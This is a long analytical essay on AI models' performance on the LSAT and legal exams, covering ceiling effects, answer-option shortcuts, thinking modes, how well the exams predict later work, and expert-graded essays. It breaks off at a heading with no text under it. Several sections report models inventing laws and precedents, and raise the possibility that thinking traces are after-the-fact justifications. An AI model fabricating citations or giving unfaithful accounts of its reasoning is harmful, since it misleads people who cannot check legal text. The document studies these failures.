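A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy for many of those taking it. They score at or near the top, so the test can no longer show which of them is better or whether any of them has improved.

The LSAT is poorly suited to ranking the strongest models because LSAC designs it for people, and most of its questions need to distinguish between ordinary candidates. Those questions do little to rank a model that almost never misses them, so its result depends on the few hardest ones.

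Suppose one model answers 99% of questions correctly and another answers 99.9% correctly. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes, which is a large difference for anyone who relies on its answers. On a test where 76 correct answers are enough for a 180, the first model would get a 180 about 82% of the time and the second about 99.7% of the time, so their scores would usually be the same.

The simplest remedy is to use more questions and count the mistakes. On 1,037 questions, the first model would miss about ten and the second about one. This already works for some of Ku's models. GPT-5 missed 12 of the older questions and Kimi missed 29, a gap unlikely to be due to chance, although Kimi was ahead on the April test. But once the best models miss only one or two questions in ten tests, testers would need thousands of new questions to rank them, and LSAC releases only a few tests at a time.

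When two models both get the maximum score on a test, the test can hide a difference between them. For the newspaper article *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, Jung (2026) gave AI models the English reading and math questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got all 28 English questions and all 46 math questions right. The free version of ChatGPT also got every English question right, but only 32 of the math questions, so the two would seem equally capable from the English section alone. The comparison was informal, and the models had different settings and tools, which may explain some of the gap in math.

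A model can at best tie the top human scorers on the LSAT, because people earn the maximum score of 180 every year. It can outscore every human candidate only on an exam where none of them reaches the maximum. When the Tokyo company LifePrompt gave the latest version of ChatGPT the University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exams, the model scored higher than the best human entrant, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026).

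### Looking for a harder test

No one seems to have published results on an official LSAT for the strongest models released since Ku's paper. Researchers who want to compare current models on legal reasoning need a test on which those models still make mistakes.

One candidate is LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) covers 149 models. On October 1, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The top three are within 0.3 points of each other, even though their scores seem to leave plenty of room for improvement.

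The leading models may be about equally good at these tasks, or LegalBench may have a practical ceiling well below 100%. If some of its questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, even a perfect lawyer would lose points on them. Checking the questions that all the top models get wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

Another approach is to write new questions meant to make models fail. Turing's *Stress-Testing Frontier Models with 2K+ Expert-Written LSAT Questions* describes more than 2,000 LSAT-style questions, including logic games, that the company produced for an AI developer. Turing sorted the models' failures into more than 20 types, such as misreading a negation or confusing "some" with "all". This could be very useful for finding and fixing a model's weaknesses.

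A set of questions chosen because a certain model gets them wrong is of limited use for comparing models with people. That model will score terribly by design, and a different model may do better just because nobody selected the questions against it. The questions also have no conversion table, since LSAC has not tested them on thousands of candidates. A fair comparison would require giving the same questions to strong human test-takers and to models that played no part in choosing them.

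## Experiments that change the questions or the model's thinking

A harder test could rank the best models, but its total scores would still show little about how those models reach their answers. Researchers can learn more from a controlled experiment, in which they give a model the same questions twice, changing one thing the second time, such as the order of the options, and check which answers change.

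Shuffling the answer options can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its total score, so it is useful to compare the answers question by question. One of the two small models in Ku's study got 56.7% of the 1,037 older LSAT questions right with the options in their original order and 57.5% with the options shuffled. But 150 of its right answers became wrong and 158 of its wrong answers became right, which together make up 30% of all the questions. GPT-5's total also barely changed, but only five of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

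### Logic games in 2024

In one of the logic games that Malik collected, a publisher has to schedule six cookbooks, K, L, M, N, O and P, for fall or spring. M and P must come out in different seasons, and K and N in the same season. If K is in the fall, so is O. If M is in the fall, N is in the spring. The question is which two books could join M in the fall. If M is in the fall, P and N must be in the spring, and K must be there with N, so only L and O are left.

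GPT-4 got 30% of Malik's 413 logic-game questions right with a plain prompt and 33% when asked to think step by step, compared with 20% for blind guessing. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 2 got 26% and GPT-3.5 got 23%. Adding a worked example lowered GPT-4's score to 28%. Malik suggests that games differ so much that one example can push a model toward the wrong method.

Malik also checked the models' reasoning by hand on 20 questions. Both models often reversed a rule. In one game, the rule is that Grant is on stage whenever any of the women is, but GPT-3.5 applied it as if one of the women must be on stage whenever Grant is.

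The models did better when they could retry the questions they got wrong. Malik used 43 questions from games like the one about cookbooks, which sort everything into two groups. GPT-4 got 19 right at first. For each of the other 24, Malik told the model that its answer was wrong, asked it to diagnose the mistake, and had it try again with the diagnosis in the prompt. It got 11 of them right, which raised its total to 30, or 70%.

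That 70% is not comparable with the 33%, because GPT-4 started at 44% on these games and received help that no LSAT candidate gets. Someone who knows an answer is wrong and guesses among the other four options will be right a quarter of the time, which would have raised GPT-4's score to about 58%. GPT-4 did better than that, and luck alone would produce such a good result only about 2% of the time. GPT-3.5 corrected 11 of its 34 mistakes, which is not clearly better than guessing.

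The diagnoses seem to have helped GPT-4. Whenever it identified the real mistake, its second answer was right. A second attempt without a diagnosis would have been a useful control, because Malik used a setting at which the model's answers vary between attempts.

### Puzzles that models solve now

Researchers still test models on logic games, as in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *AlgoPilot* (2026). However, simpler puzzles give the clearest record of progress.

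In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), McGinness and Baumgartner tested three leading models from each of three dates: December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. They used software to generate 300 true-or-false puzzles that take one to three steps to solve. The statements in the puzzles are deliberately false, so knowledge of the real world doesn't help, and some are irrelevant. To give an invented example, if every cat is a reptile, every reptile is made of glass, and Tom is a cat, is it true or false that Tom is made of glass?

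With a plain prompt, the 2023 models usually wrote only "True" or "False", and they did worst. The 2024 models were significantly better than GPT-4 only when the prompt gave no worked example or strategy, probably because the newer models worked step by step without being asked. By June 2025, two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, had nearly perfect scores.

These puzzles are much easier than a typical logic game, so a perfect score on them doesn't mean a model can do the games. OpenAI's result for o1, which got almost all LSAT questions right in September 2024, is better evidence if the company used a test in the old format, as it seems to have done for GPT-4. A model can't get nearly everything right on such a test while failing most of the games.

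### Answering without the question

The options in a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the answer. The right option may be slightly longer than the others, or the only one that sounds reasonable. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for such clues when they built ReClor, the dataset of LSAT and GMAT questions. They trained five language models on the answer options without the arguments or the questions. They trained each model four times from different random starting points and called a test question "easy" if any model got it right all four times.

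By luck, each model would have done this on about four of the 1,000 test questions. Together, the five models did it on 440. Here is how a larger model from the same period, RoBERTa, compared with graduate students on the two parts of the test:

| | Easy questions (440) | Hard questions (560) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa, full question | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| Graduate students, full question | 57.1% | 67.2% |

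On the easy questions, RoBERTa gained only six points from reading the argument, so most of its success there came from the answer options. The students did, if anything, better on the hard questions than on the easy ones, although they answered only 100 questions. Part of RoBERTa's gap between easy and hard questions arose because the researchers sorted the questions by what similar models could answer. But RoBERTa got 60% of the hard questions wrong, which a model that understood the arguments would not have done.

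Current models can also score well above chance without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5, only the answer options from three general-knowledge and science tests. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on grade-school science. Letting the models reason first improved their scores in 15 of 36 comparisons without the question and 25 of 36 with it.

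Some of this was a cheap trick. One question had the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which was right, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong. (The question was about which one best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat.)

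In other cases, the models inferred the missing question and answered it. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts from the science test. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

The same thing could happen on the LSAT. The five options in the question about playing cards mention cards in Quebec, paper currency in China and a coin shortage in Massachusetts. A good reader could guess from these that the argument is about who first issued paper money, and that it matters whether the cards were made of paper. Guessing this takes real skill, even though the reader hasn't seen the argument. Ku always gave the models the full question, so the study doesn't show how many LSAT questions they could answer from the options alone.

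### Replacing the right answer

Another way to catch a model that picks whatever looks right is to remove the right answer. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, took ReClor's questions and replaced each correct option with "none of the other options is correct". They also tried shuffling the options. The results for GPT-4 were:

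| Version of the questions | GPT-4's correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Options shuffled | 84% |
| Right answer replaced | 15% |
| Both changes | 13% |

LReasoner, Microsoft's specialized system, fell from 73% to 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Bao and colleagues conclude that such models may lack strong logical reasoning abilities.

I think a fall from 87% to 15% is too large for that explanation alone.

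A model that reasoned badly should score near 25%, so GPT-4 must have been avoiding the new option. Test writers often include "none of the above" as a wrong answer, and a model can pick up that pattern in training. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) supports this. On follow-up questions to ReClor where "none" was right, accuracy was 14% with ordinary examples in the prompt and 41% when one example had "none" as its answer.

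The altered questions are also sometimes unfair. Questions about what would most strengthen or weaken an argument make up about a fifth of ReClor's test. If the best option is removed, the second best may still weaken the argument a little, so it isn't obvious that "none" is correct. Bao and colleagues also told GPT-4 to return only a letter, so it couldn't reject the options one by one in writing. Asking for written steps helped GPT-4, but the questions were still hard for it.

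In 2025, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, in *None of the Others*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including two trained to reason. They used MMLU, which is public, and a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. The table gives the results in English:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, "none" | Private exam, original | Private exam, "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
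| DeepSeek-R1 70B (reasoning, distilled) | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Scores fell much less for the reasoning models than for GPT-3.5, though o3-mini still lost 24 points on MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the smaller losses on the private exam as a sign that models had memorized parts of MMLU. That may be right, but the entrance questions are also easier than many of MMLU's, and three wrong options are easier to reject when you know the subject well.

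People may also have trouble with questions that include a "none of the above" option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) describes parallel patterns in humans and models. Without human scores on the same altered questions, it is hard to tell how much of a model's drop in score reflects poor reasoning. The experiment also covers general knowledge, so a version with official LSAT questions and current reasoning models would be more informative.

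### Prompts and shuffled options on the LSAT

Ku tried three prompts. The basic one just asked for the answer. The second told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect 180 and gave it a five-step method that included finding the conclusion and giving a reason to eliminate each wrong option. The third told it to respond with only a letter.

On the 1,037 older questions, no leading model's accuracy varied by more than 0.8 percentage points across the three prompts, whereas GPT-4's bar exam score depended heavily on the prompt. The prompt probably matters less now because a reasoning model already works through the options before it answers. The expert prompt adds an instruction to do what the model does anyway, and the letter-only prompt shortens the visible answer without stopping the thinking.

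A result like this can also come from having too little data to detect a difference. Ku therefore also tested whether the data ruled out a difference of more than two points. They did in every comparison for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For the weaker models they sometimes did not, so a modest effect of the prompt is still possible.

Shuffling the answer options changed the leading models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Option order affected older models more. In some of Malik's experiments, GPT-3.5 got about 30% of questions right when the correct answer was option E and 17% when it was option A.

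### Taking a vote among five answers

Ku also had each model answer every question five times and took the most common answer. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are random, because the right answer should then win most of the time, but it can't fix a mistake the model makes every time.

Ku concludes that voting recovered only a handful of errors, since the leading models' mistakes were nearly always the same. The published percentages allow a closer look. These are the numbers of wrong answers out of 1,037:

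| Model | Basic run | First of the five answers | Majority of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 25 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 29 | 17 |
| QwQ-32B | 70 | 57 | 53 |

Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 97.3% to 99.0%, but it fixed 18 of the model's 28 mistakes and introduced no new ones, so most of the mistakes did not repeat.

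On the other hand, GPT-5's first answers in this experiment were strangely bad. It missed 28 questions, compared with only 12 to 15 in each of its four other runs with thinking on, and Ku doesn't explain why. With voting, it made just two fewer mistakes than in the basic run. The same is roughly true of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. Kimi's result is the clearest, because it made 29 mistakes both in the basic run and in the first of its five answers to each question. Voting fixed 14 of the mistakes in those first answers and introduced two new ones, which left 17.

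### Turning the thinking off

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were the only two of Ku's models that let users switch off the thinking phase. Without it, GPT-5's accuracy on the older questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude's fell from 97.9% to 95.4%. The wrong answers were divided like this:

| Model and section | Wrong with thinking | Wrong without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Logical Reasoning (633) | 6 | 30 |
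| GPT-5, Reading Comprehension (404) | 6 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4, Logical Reasoning (633) | 13 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4, Reading Comprehension (404) | 9 | 10 |

GPT-5 made about four times as many mistakes without thinking as with it, and Claude about twice as many. Within the two runs that Ku compared, these differences are far too large to be chance. But the effect for GPT-5 shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.8 if we compare its 47 mistakes without thinking to the 28 from the voting experiment. Thinking probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

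Ku reports in the abstract that turning off thinking lowered accuracy by as much as 8 percentage points. That figure comes from the April 2025 test, where Claude got 76 of 77 questions right with thinking and 70 without. In another run with thinking, Claude got only 72, so the true effect on that test may be much smaller.

Ku also reports that thinking mainly helps with Logical Reasoning. This is clear for Claude, which made 25 more mistakes in that section without thinking and only one more in Reading Comprehension. The evidence for GPT-5 is weak. Logical Reasoning accounted for 24 of its 35 extra mistakes, but that section has 61% of the questions, so we would expect about 21 if thinking helped equally with both.

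### Is thinking necessary?

Ku calls the thinking phase "necessary but not sufficient" for the leading models' performance. The "not sufficient" part is well supported, because the two small models write long thinking traces and still get fewer than 64% of the questions right.

The first half is too strong. Both models got more than 95% of the older questions right without a thinking phase, and more than 90% of the April test. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, its chance of a perfect score on 77 questions would be about 39% with thinking and 3% without:

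0.955⁷⁷ ≈ 0.03

Thinking makes a perfect score much more likely, but a model could occasionally get one without it.

Switching off the thinking phase may not stop a model from reasoning in writing, either. Claude's visible answer to the question about playing cards goes through all five options, even though its thinking trace already had. With thinking off, the model could have done the same work in its answer, and Ku doesn't report whether it did. Combining the letter-only prompt with thinking off would have been a better test, because the model would have had nowhere to write its steps.

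If the models still got about 95% right under those conditions, we would know that they can answer most LSAT questions without writing out their reasoning. If their scores fell sharply, written reasoning would matter much more than Ku's experiment suggests.

### Training a scorer to choose the best answer

In the last experiment, Ku tried to improve one of the small models, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model answered each question on the April 2025 test five times, and a trained scorer chose the answer with the best thinking trace.

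To train the scorer, Ku used 209 questions from two other official tests, along with LSAC's explanations of why each option is right or wrong. Each trace could earn two points per option, one for judging the option correctly and one for giving the same reason as the official explanation. Traces that ended in a right answer averaged 89% of the maximum score, and those that ended in a wrong answer averaged 47%. Ku then trained a copy of the small model to predict these scores.

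| Method | Logical Reasoning (50) | Reading Comprehension (27) | Total (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 52.0% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Majority of five | 50.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Scorer's choice of five | 62.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |

The scorer got nine more questions right than the model's first answers did, and the gain was larger in Reading Comprehension (14.8 points) than in Logical Reasoning (10 points). Ku writes that the gains were mostly in Logical Reasoning, but this is true only in comparison with voting.

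The scorer's advantage over voting is also uncertain. It was right on nine questions that voting got wrong, so it must have been wrong on three that voting got right. A split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

Ku sees the result as evidence that more rigorous reasoning leads to better answers. Ku found that the nine traces examined each option more carefully than the majority did. But the scorer was also instructed to predict how likely the reasoning was to produce the correct answer, so it may have learned partly to recognize right answers, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

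### What a thinking trace shows

A thinking trace sometimes looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, though it may not be one. On the question about playing cards, the smaller Llama model's trace alternates between two wrong options, includes complaints about going in circles, and ends by choosing one of them with obvious expressions of doubt.

But a model could also settle on an answer early and then write a plausible argument for it, and the trace would look the same to a reader. For GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, Ku could see only summaries of the traces, which are even less direct evidence of what the model did.

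McGinness and Baumgartner compared the models' written steps with the full list of facts and rules needed to solve each puzzle, and reviewed 835 responses by hand. This check can show that an argument is complete and in the right order, but the model may still have written it after reaching its answer.

Balepur and colleagues ran three other checks. The models usually kept the same answer when they reasoned first, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned clues that the researchers had planted in the options. The researchers therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence". A model that chose its answer first and justified it afterwards would also pass the first two checks. The third is more useful because it shows that models don't always leave an embarrassing clue out of their traces.

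In Ku's experiment, turning thinking off changed the result on a few percent of the questions. On most of the others, the model was right either way, so its trace may describe work it didn't need to do to answer. A more direct test would be to insert a mistake into a trace and see whether the final answer changes.

### Robust answers, inference and human reasoning

Ku's experiments give good evidence that the leading models' LSAT answers are robust to changes in the prompt and the order of the options. Those changes are fairly mild, since the argument and the right option keep their wording. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, from ICML 2026, tested harsher changes on puzzles made of rules of the form "A or B", where the model has to decide whether all the rules can be true together. Accuracy changed sharply when the researchers altered a puzzle's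 logical structure but kept its surface features. A model with a high average can therefore still fail on a particular kind of problem.

Giving the same answer after the options are shuffled doesn't prove that a model worked it out, since the model could still recognize a memorized option. New problems provide better evidence of inference. McGinness and Baumgartner's puzzles were freshly generated and full of false statements, so a model could hardly recall the answers, and the best models of 2025 still got nearly all of them right. The benefit of thinking on the LSAT also suggests inference, because a model probably wouldn't need extra steps to retrieve an answer it had simply memorized, though they could help with a half-remembered one.

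A model's mistakes are better evidence of whether it reasons as people do than its right answers, which can't settle the question. If its reasoning is similar, it should tend to do worse on the questions that people find harder. Malik found some sign of this in 2024, when GPT-4 got 39% of the easiest logic game questions right, compared with 33% overall.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave seven reasoning models 6,235 questions from the LSAT, the GMAT, China's civil service exam and other tests, and each model got about 80% right. In a comparison with people, the models got 86% on questions that only 18% of people had answered correctly, and 0% on questions that 63% of people had.

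The difference is large, but each figure is based on only seven answers. Seven models were tested, so each group may well be a single question that every model answered once. Five questions are too few to show whether models and people find the same things difficult, especially if the answer key is wrong for one or two of them.

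## Written answers, legal work and what the exams predict

Law schools value LSAT scores because students with high scores tend to get better grades, and states require the bar exam because they expect people who pass it to be competent lawyers. A model's high score would mean much more if it supported the same predictions. Researchers have measured how well the exams predict people's later performance, but for models the closest evidence comes from written exams marked by legal experts and from tests of legal tasks.

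### LSAT scores and law school grades

LSAC regularly compares students' LSAT scores with their grades in the first year of law school. LSAC's *Summary of 2020-2024 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2025) reports the results as correlations, where 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The average correlation between LSAT scores and first-year grades at the same school was between 0.38 and 0.42 in the five studies. These are the figures for 2024:

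| Predictor of first-year grades | Students who enrolled | Applicants (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Undergraduate grades | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The estimates for applicants correct for restriction of range. A school whose students average 160 on the LSAT enrolls few people with a 145, and most people with a 175 go somewhere more selective. Its students therefore have similar scores, and such small differences don't predict much. Rejected applicants never get grades at the school, so LSAC has to estimate how strong the correlation would be across everyone who applied.

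If LSAT scores and grades both follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.42 means that a student whose score is one standard deviation above the school's average has about a 68% chance of above-average grades. That is useful to an admissions office, but most of the variation in grades has other causes. LSAT scores account for about 18% of the variation among enrolled students and 36% among applicants, calculated by squaring the correlation for each group.

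LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* (2026) adds another year of data and reports the same average correlations, 0.42 and 0.60. At individual schools, the correlation among enrolled students ranged from 0.15 to 0.61.

The students in that study had all started law school by fall 2024, so they took the LSAT while it still had logic games. In LSAC's *Keeping Up to Data* (2025), Topczewski expects the current format to predict grades just as well, but explains that LSAC needs a year of grades from people who took it to check this. Those people began law school in 2025, so the first results will probably come out in early 2027. Kimi K2 Thinking got its perfect score on the current format, and LSAC has not yet measured how well that format predicts people's grades.

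### How much of the prediction comes from speed

Henderson (2004), in *The LSAT, Law School Exams and Meritocracy*, argues that the LSAT predicts grades partly because both the LSAT and law school exams reward speed. Testing specialists generally treat speed and reasoning as separate abilities with little or no correlation. A person who reasons well but slowly could therefore do badly on both the LSAT and a three-hour law exam.

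Henderson separated the grades at two law schools by type of assessment. In-class exams lasted about three hours and take-home exams usually 8 to 24 hours, while papers had no comparable time limit. If speed matters, LSAT scores should predict in-class exam grades best. The correlations were:

| Type of assessment | National school, first year | National school, all years | Regional school, first year | Regional school, all years |
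|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-class exams | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Take-home exams | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Papers | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The national school's figures are lower partly because most of its students were in the top 10% on the LSAT. Among its transfer students, who had a wider range of scores, the correlation with final grades was 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the whole group.

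LSAT scores predicted in-class exam grades best at both schools, which supports Henderson's argument. But at the regional school they predicted grades on papers better than grades on take-home exams, which speed can't explain. Courses with take-home exams made up only about 6% of credit hours there, and a few professors wrote and graded those exams, so the take-home figures are less reliable. Papers also require research and revision, which the LSAT doesn't test. Henderson acknowledges that the evidence is indirect and that a better study would measure each student's speed separately.

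If Henderson is right, a high LSAT score is partly evidence that a person can reason well under time pressure. Ku's models had no time limit, so their scores don't provide that evidence. LSAT scores also correlate only weakly with grades on papers, which is a reason for caution in using them to predict long written work, even by people.

### Bar scores and later practice

There is less evidence that a high bar exam score predicts good legal work. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2024) combined Nevada bar results with a survey of new lawyers and ratings from supervisors, colleagues and judges. It found little relationship between these ratings and scores on either the MBE or the essays. The study included 524 lawyers, according to UC Law SF (2025), where some of the researchers work. Nevada Lawyer (2023), a magazine for the state's lawyers, calls the relationship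 with MBE scores "negligible, although positive". It also reports a modest correlation between judges' ratings and scores on the written parts of the exam.

This doesn't show that the exam is useless for licensing. Everyone in the study had passed, so it provides no evidence about how people who failed would have done as lawyers. Ratings are also an imprecise measure of skill, which hides some of any real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between bar scores and skill were 0.30 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.5. The study would then measure a correlation of only about 0.21:

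0.30 × √0.5 ≈ 0.21

Klein (1983), in *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills*, gave 485 bar applicants a two-day practical test of basic oral and written legal tasks. He concluded that the bar exam and the practical test measured "similar but not identical skills".

Studies of whether bar scores predict misconduct have reached different results. Anderson and Muller's 2017 essay *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, as summarized in *Predictors of Bar Passage*, found that California lawyers with lower bar scores were more likely to face discipline during their careers. A study summarized on a Public Citizen blog compared states, using disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018, and found no evidence that a higher pass mark leads to fewer complaints or disciplinary actions. Both findings could be right, because states differ in how readily they discipline lawyers,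 which could hide an effect of the pass mark.

The LSAT doesn't reliably predict bar results within a school either. AccessLex's *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* found some predictive relationship at only 5 of 19 schools, and it usually faded by the second year. Restriction of range may again explain part of this.

### Why the predictions may not apply to models

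A correlation describes a particular group and can change when the group changes. In LSAC's figures, LSAT scores and undergraduate grades have a correlation of 0.25 among applicants to a typical school, but about −0.05 among the students who enroll. Schools rarely admit people who are weak on both measures, so an enrolled student with a low LSAT score often has high grades. If selection alone can remove a correlation among people, we shouldn't assume that the correlation holds for language models.

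In people, many skills go together because they depend on the same things, such as education, effort and general ability. Someone who can find the hidden assumption in an argument can usually also read a long contract, write a clear letter and notice when they need to look something up. The LSAT tests only a few of these skills, and law schools infer the others. A language model gets its skills from training on huge amounts of text and on tasks its developer chose, so it may have one of these skills without the rest.

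Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In a post on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with the linguist Emily Bender that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. They argue that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardized way. They also argue that even if a model hasn't seen the exact questions, it has seen so many similar ones that it can answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs.

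The point about shallow reasoning was more convincing for GPT-4 in 2023 than it is for recent reasoning models, which can solve newly generated logic puzzles. The point about practical skills doesn't depend on how a model reasons, because a model could reason very well about five answer choices and still be bad at deciding which facts in a client's file matter.

### Essays for the Japanese bar exam

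Candidates in the written part of Japan's bar exam must find the legal issues in a long story and argue them from statutes and precedents. In one question, a trader agrees to buy 5 kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen, and the candidate has to decide whether the seller can claim the price.

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave three models 21 of these questions from the 2021–2023 exams. The models answered each one with no help, with worked examples, and with worked examples plus the text of the relevant laws. Seven law faculty experts, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers out of 100. The average scores were:

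| Model | No help | Worked examples | Examples and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The overall average was 25.6. In the real exam, a score below 25% is an instant failure. The experts rated 162 answers poor, 17 adequate, 10 good and none excellent. Scores were highest in constitutional law, where o3 reached 51 without help, and lowest in civil law, where no model averaged more than 18.3. The low scores are more striking because the models could have seen all of these questions in training.

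The experts commented on 104 of the answers. When the models had no help, 28% of the comments criticized the format, such as the use of bullet points. That share fell to about 6% when the models were given worked examples. Complaints that the models had not applied the law properly to the facts fell only from 36% to 31% with the examples, and to 28% when the models also had the laws. The examples seem to have taught the models what an answer should look like without making them much better at analyzing a case.

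A law school graduate also checked every law and precedent that the models mentioned. About 15% of the 2,575 mentions of laws were wrong or invented, as were 67% of the 441 mentions of precedents. o3 had the highest error rate, at 35% without help, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. But o3 also gave many more correct citations, because it cited about 32 sources per answer, compared with five for GPT-4o. A model can keep its error rate low by citing very little, but that would weaken its legal arguments.

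The scores are hard to compare with those of human candidates. Choi and colleagues could not reproduce the official marking exactly, and the seven experts marked no human answers, so nobody knows whether they were unusually strict. All three models also date from April 2025 or earlier.

### A written judgment in Poland

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, such as a complaint from a company that lost a bid. The exam for new members includes 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the 2025 exam shortly after the human candidates, with the same time limits. Unlike the humans, they could search a database of laws and past rulings. Because the same models took both parts, their results on the two formats can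 be compared directly.

The official examining committee marked the judgments. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark them too, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis:

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by committee | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

A judgment needed 50 out of 100 points to pass, so all three models failed. Claude's 40% on multiple choice is misleading, because a limit on the rate of requests meant it answered only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly.

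Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, scored only four points below GPT-4.1 on multiple choice, but its written judgment received 8 points to GPT-4.1's 37. It lacked basic parts of a judgment and was dated before the appeal it was deciding. From the multiple-choice results alone, the two models would have seemed similar in legal ability.

All three got zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited laws that don't exist or don't apply, and GPT-4.1 analyzed a problem that was not in the case. Its judgment still looked professional enough to make a good first impression even on the committee. This is a serious risk for anyone without the expertise to check the text.

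The study has only one judgment per model, so the exact scores are uncertain. The published feedback is also contradictory, because the committee reportedly faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where the case needed one. Karp and colleagues don't report the human candidates' scores, so it's unclear how much better a typical candidate would have done.

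### Models and students in the same pile

A Thai study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), included human candidates and much newer models. Three bar examiners wrote new questions on partnerships, company directors and shareholder meetings, so no model could have seen them in training. Eight models and 42 people preparing for the bar exam answered the questions. The researchers copied the models' answers into ordinary exam booklets and did not tell the examiners that any of the candidates were models.

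Each question was worth 10 points, and these were some of the results:

| | Partnership | Director | Shareholders | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Average of 8 models | 3.00 | 5.25 | 4.88 | 13.12 |
| Average of 42 people | 3.86 | 4.45 | 3.73 | 12.04 |

The best human candidate scored 21, one point more than Claude and Gemini. The difference between the two averages is too small to mean anything with only eight models. The paper reports that two models reached the usual pass mark of 15, but three did according to its scores. The models' pass rate was therefore 38%, almost the same as the 36% for people.

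The models had the most trouble with the partnership question. Thai law has one set of rules for how partners manage the business among themselves and another for what they owe outsiders. A good answer had to distinguish the two and apply the rules on outsiders. Models that discussed only one set lost most of the marks, and three of the eight scored 0 or 1.

The Thai candidates in the study were preparing for a bar exam, yet they averaged only 40% of the available marks. The Japanese average of 25.6%, given by strict markers, may therefore be less bad than it sounds, although it is still clearly poor.

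### Can a model mark the essays?

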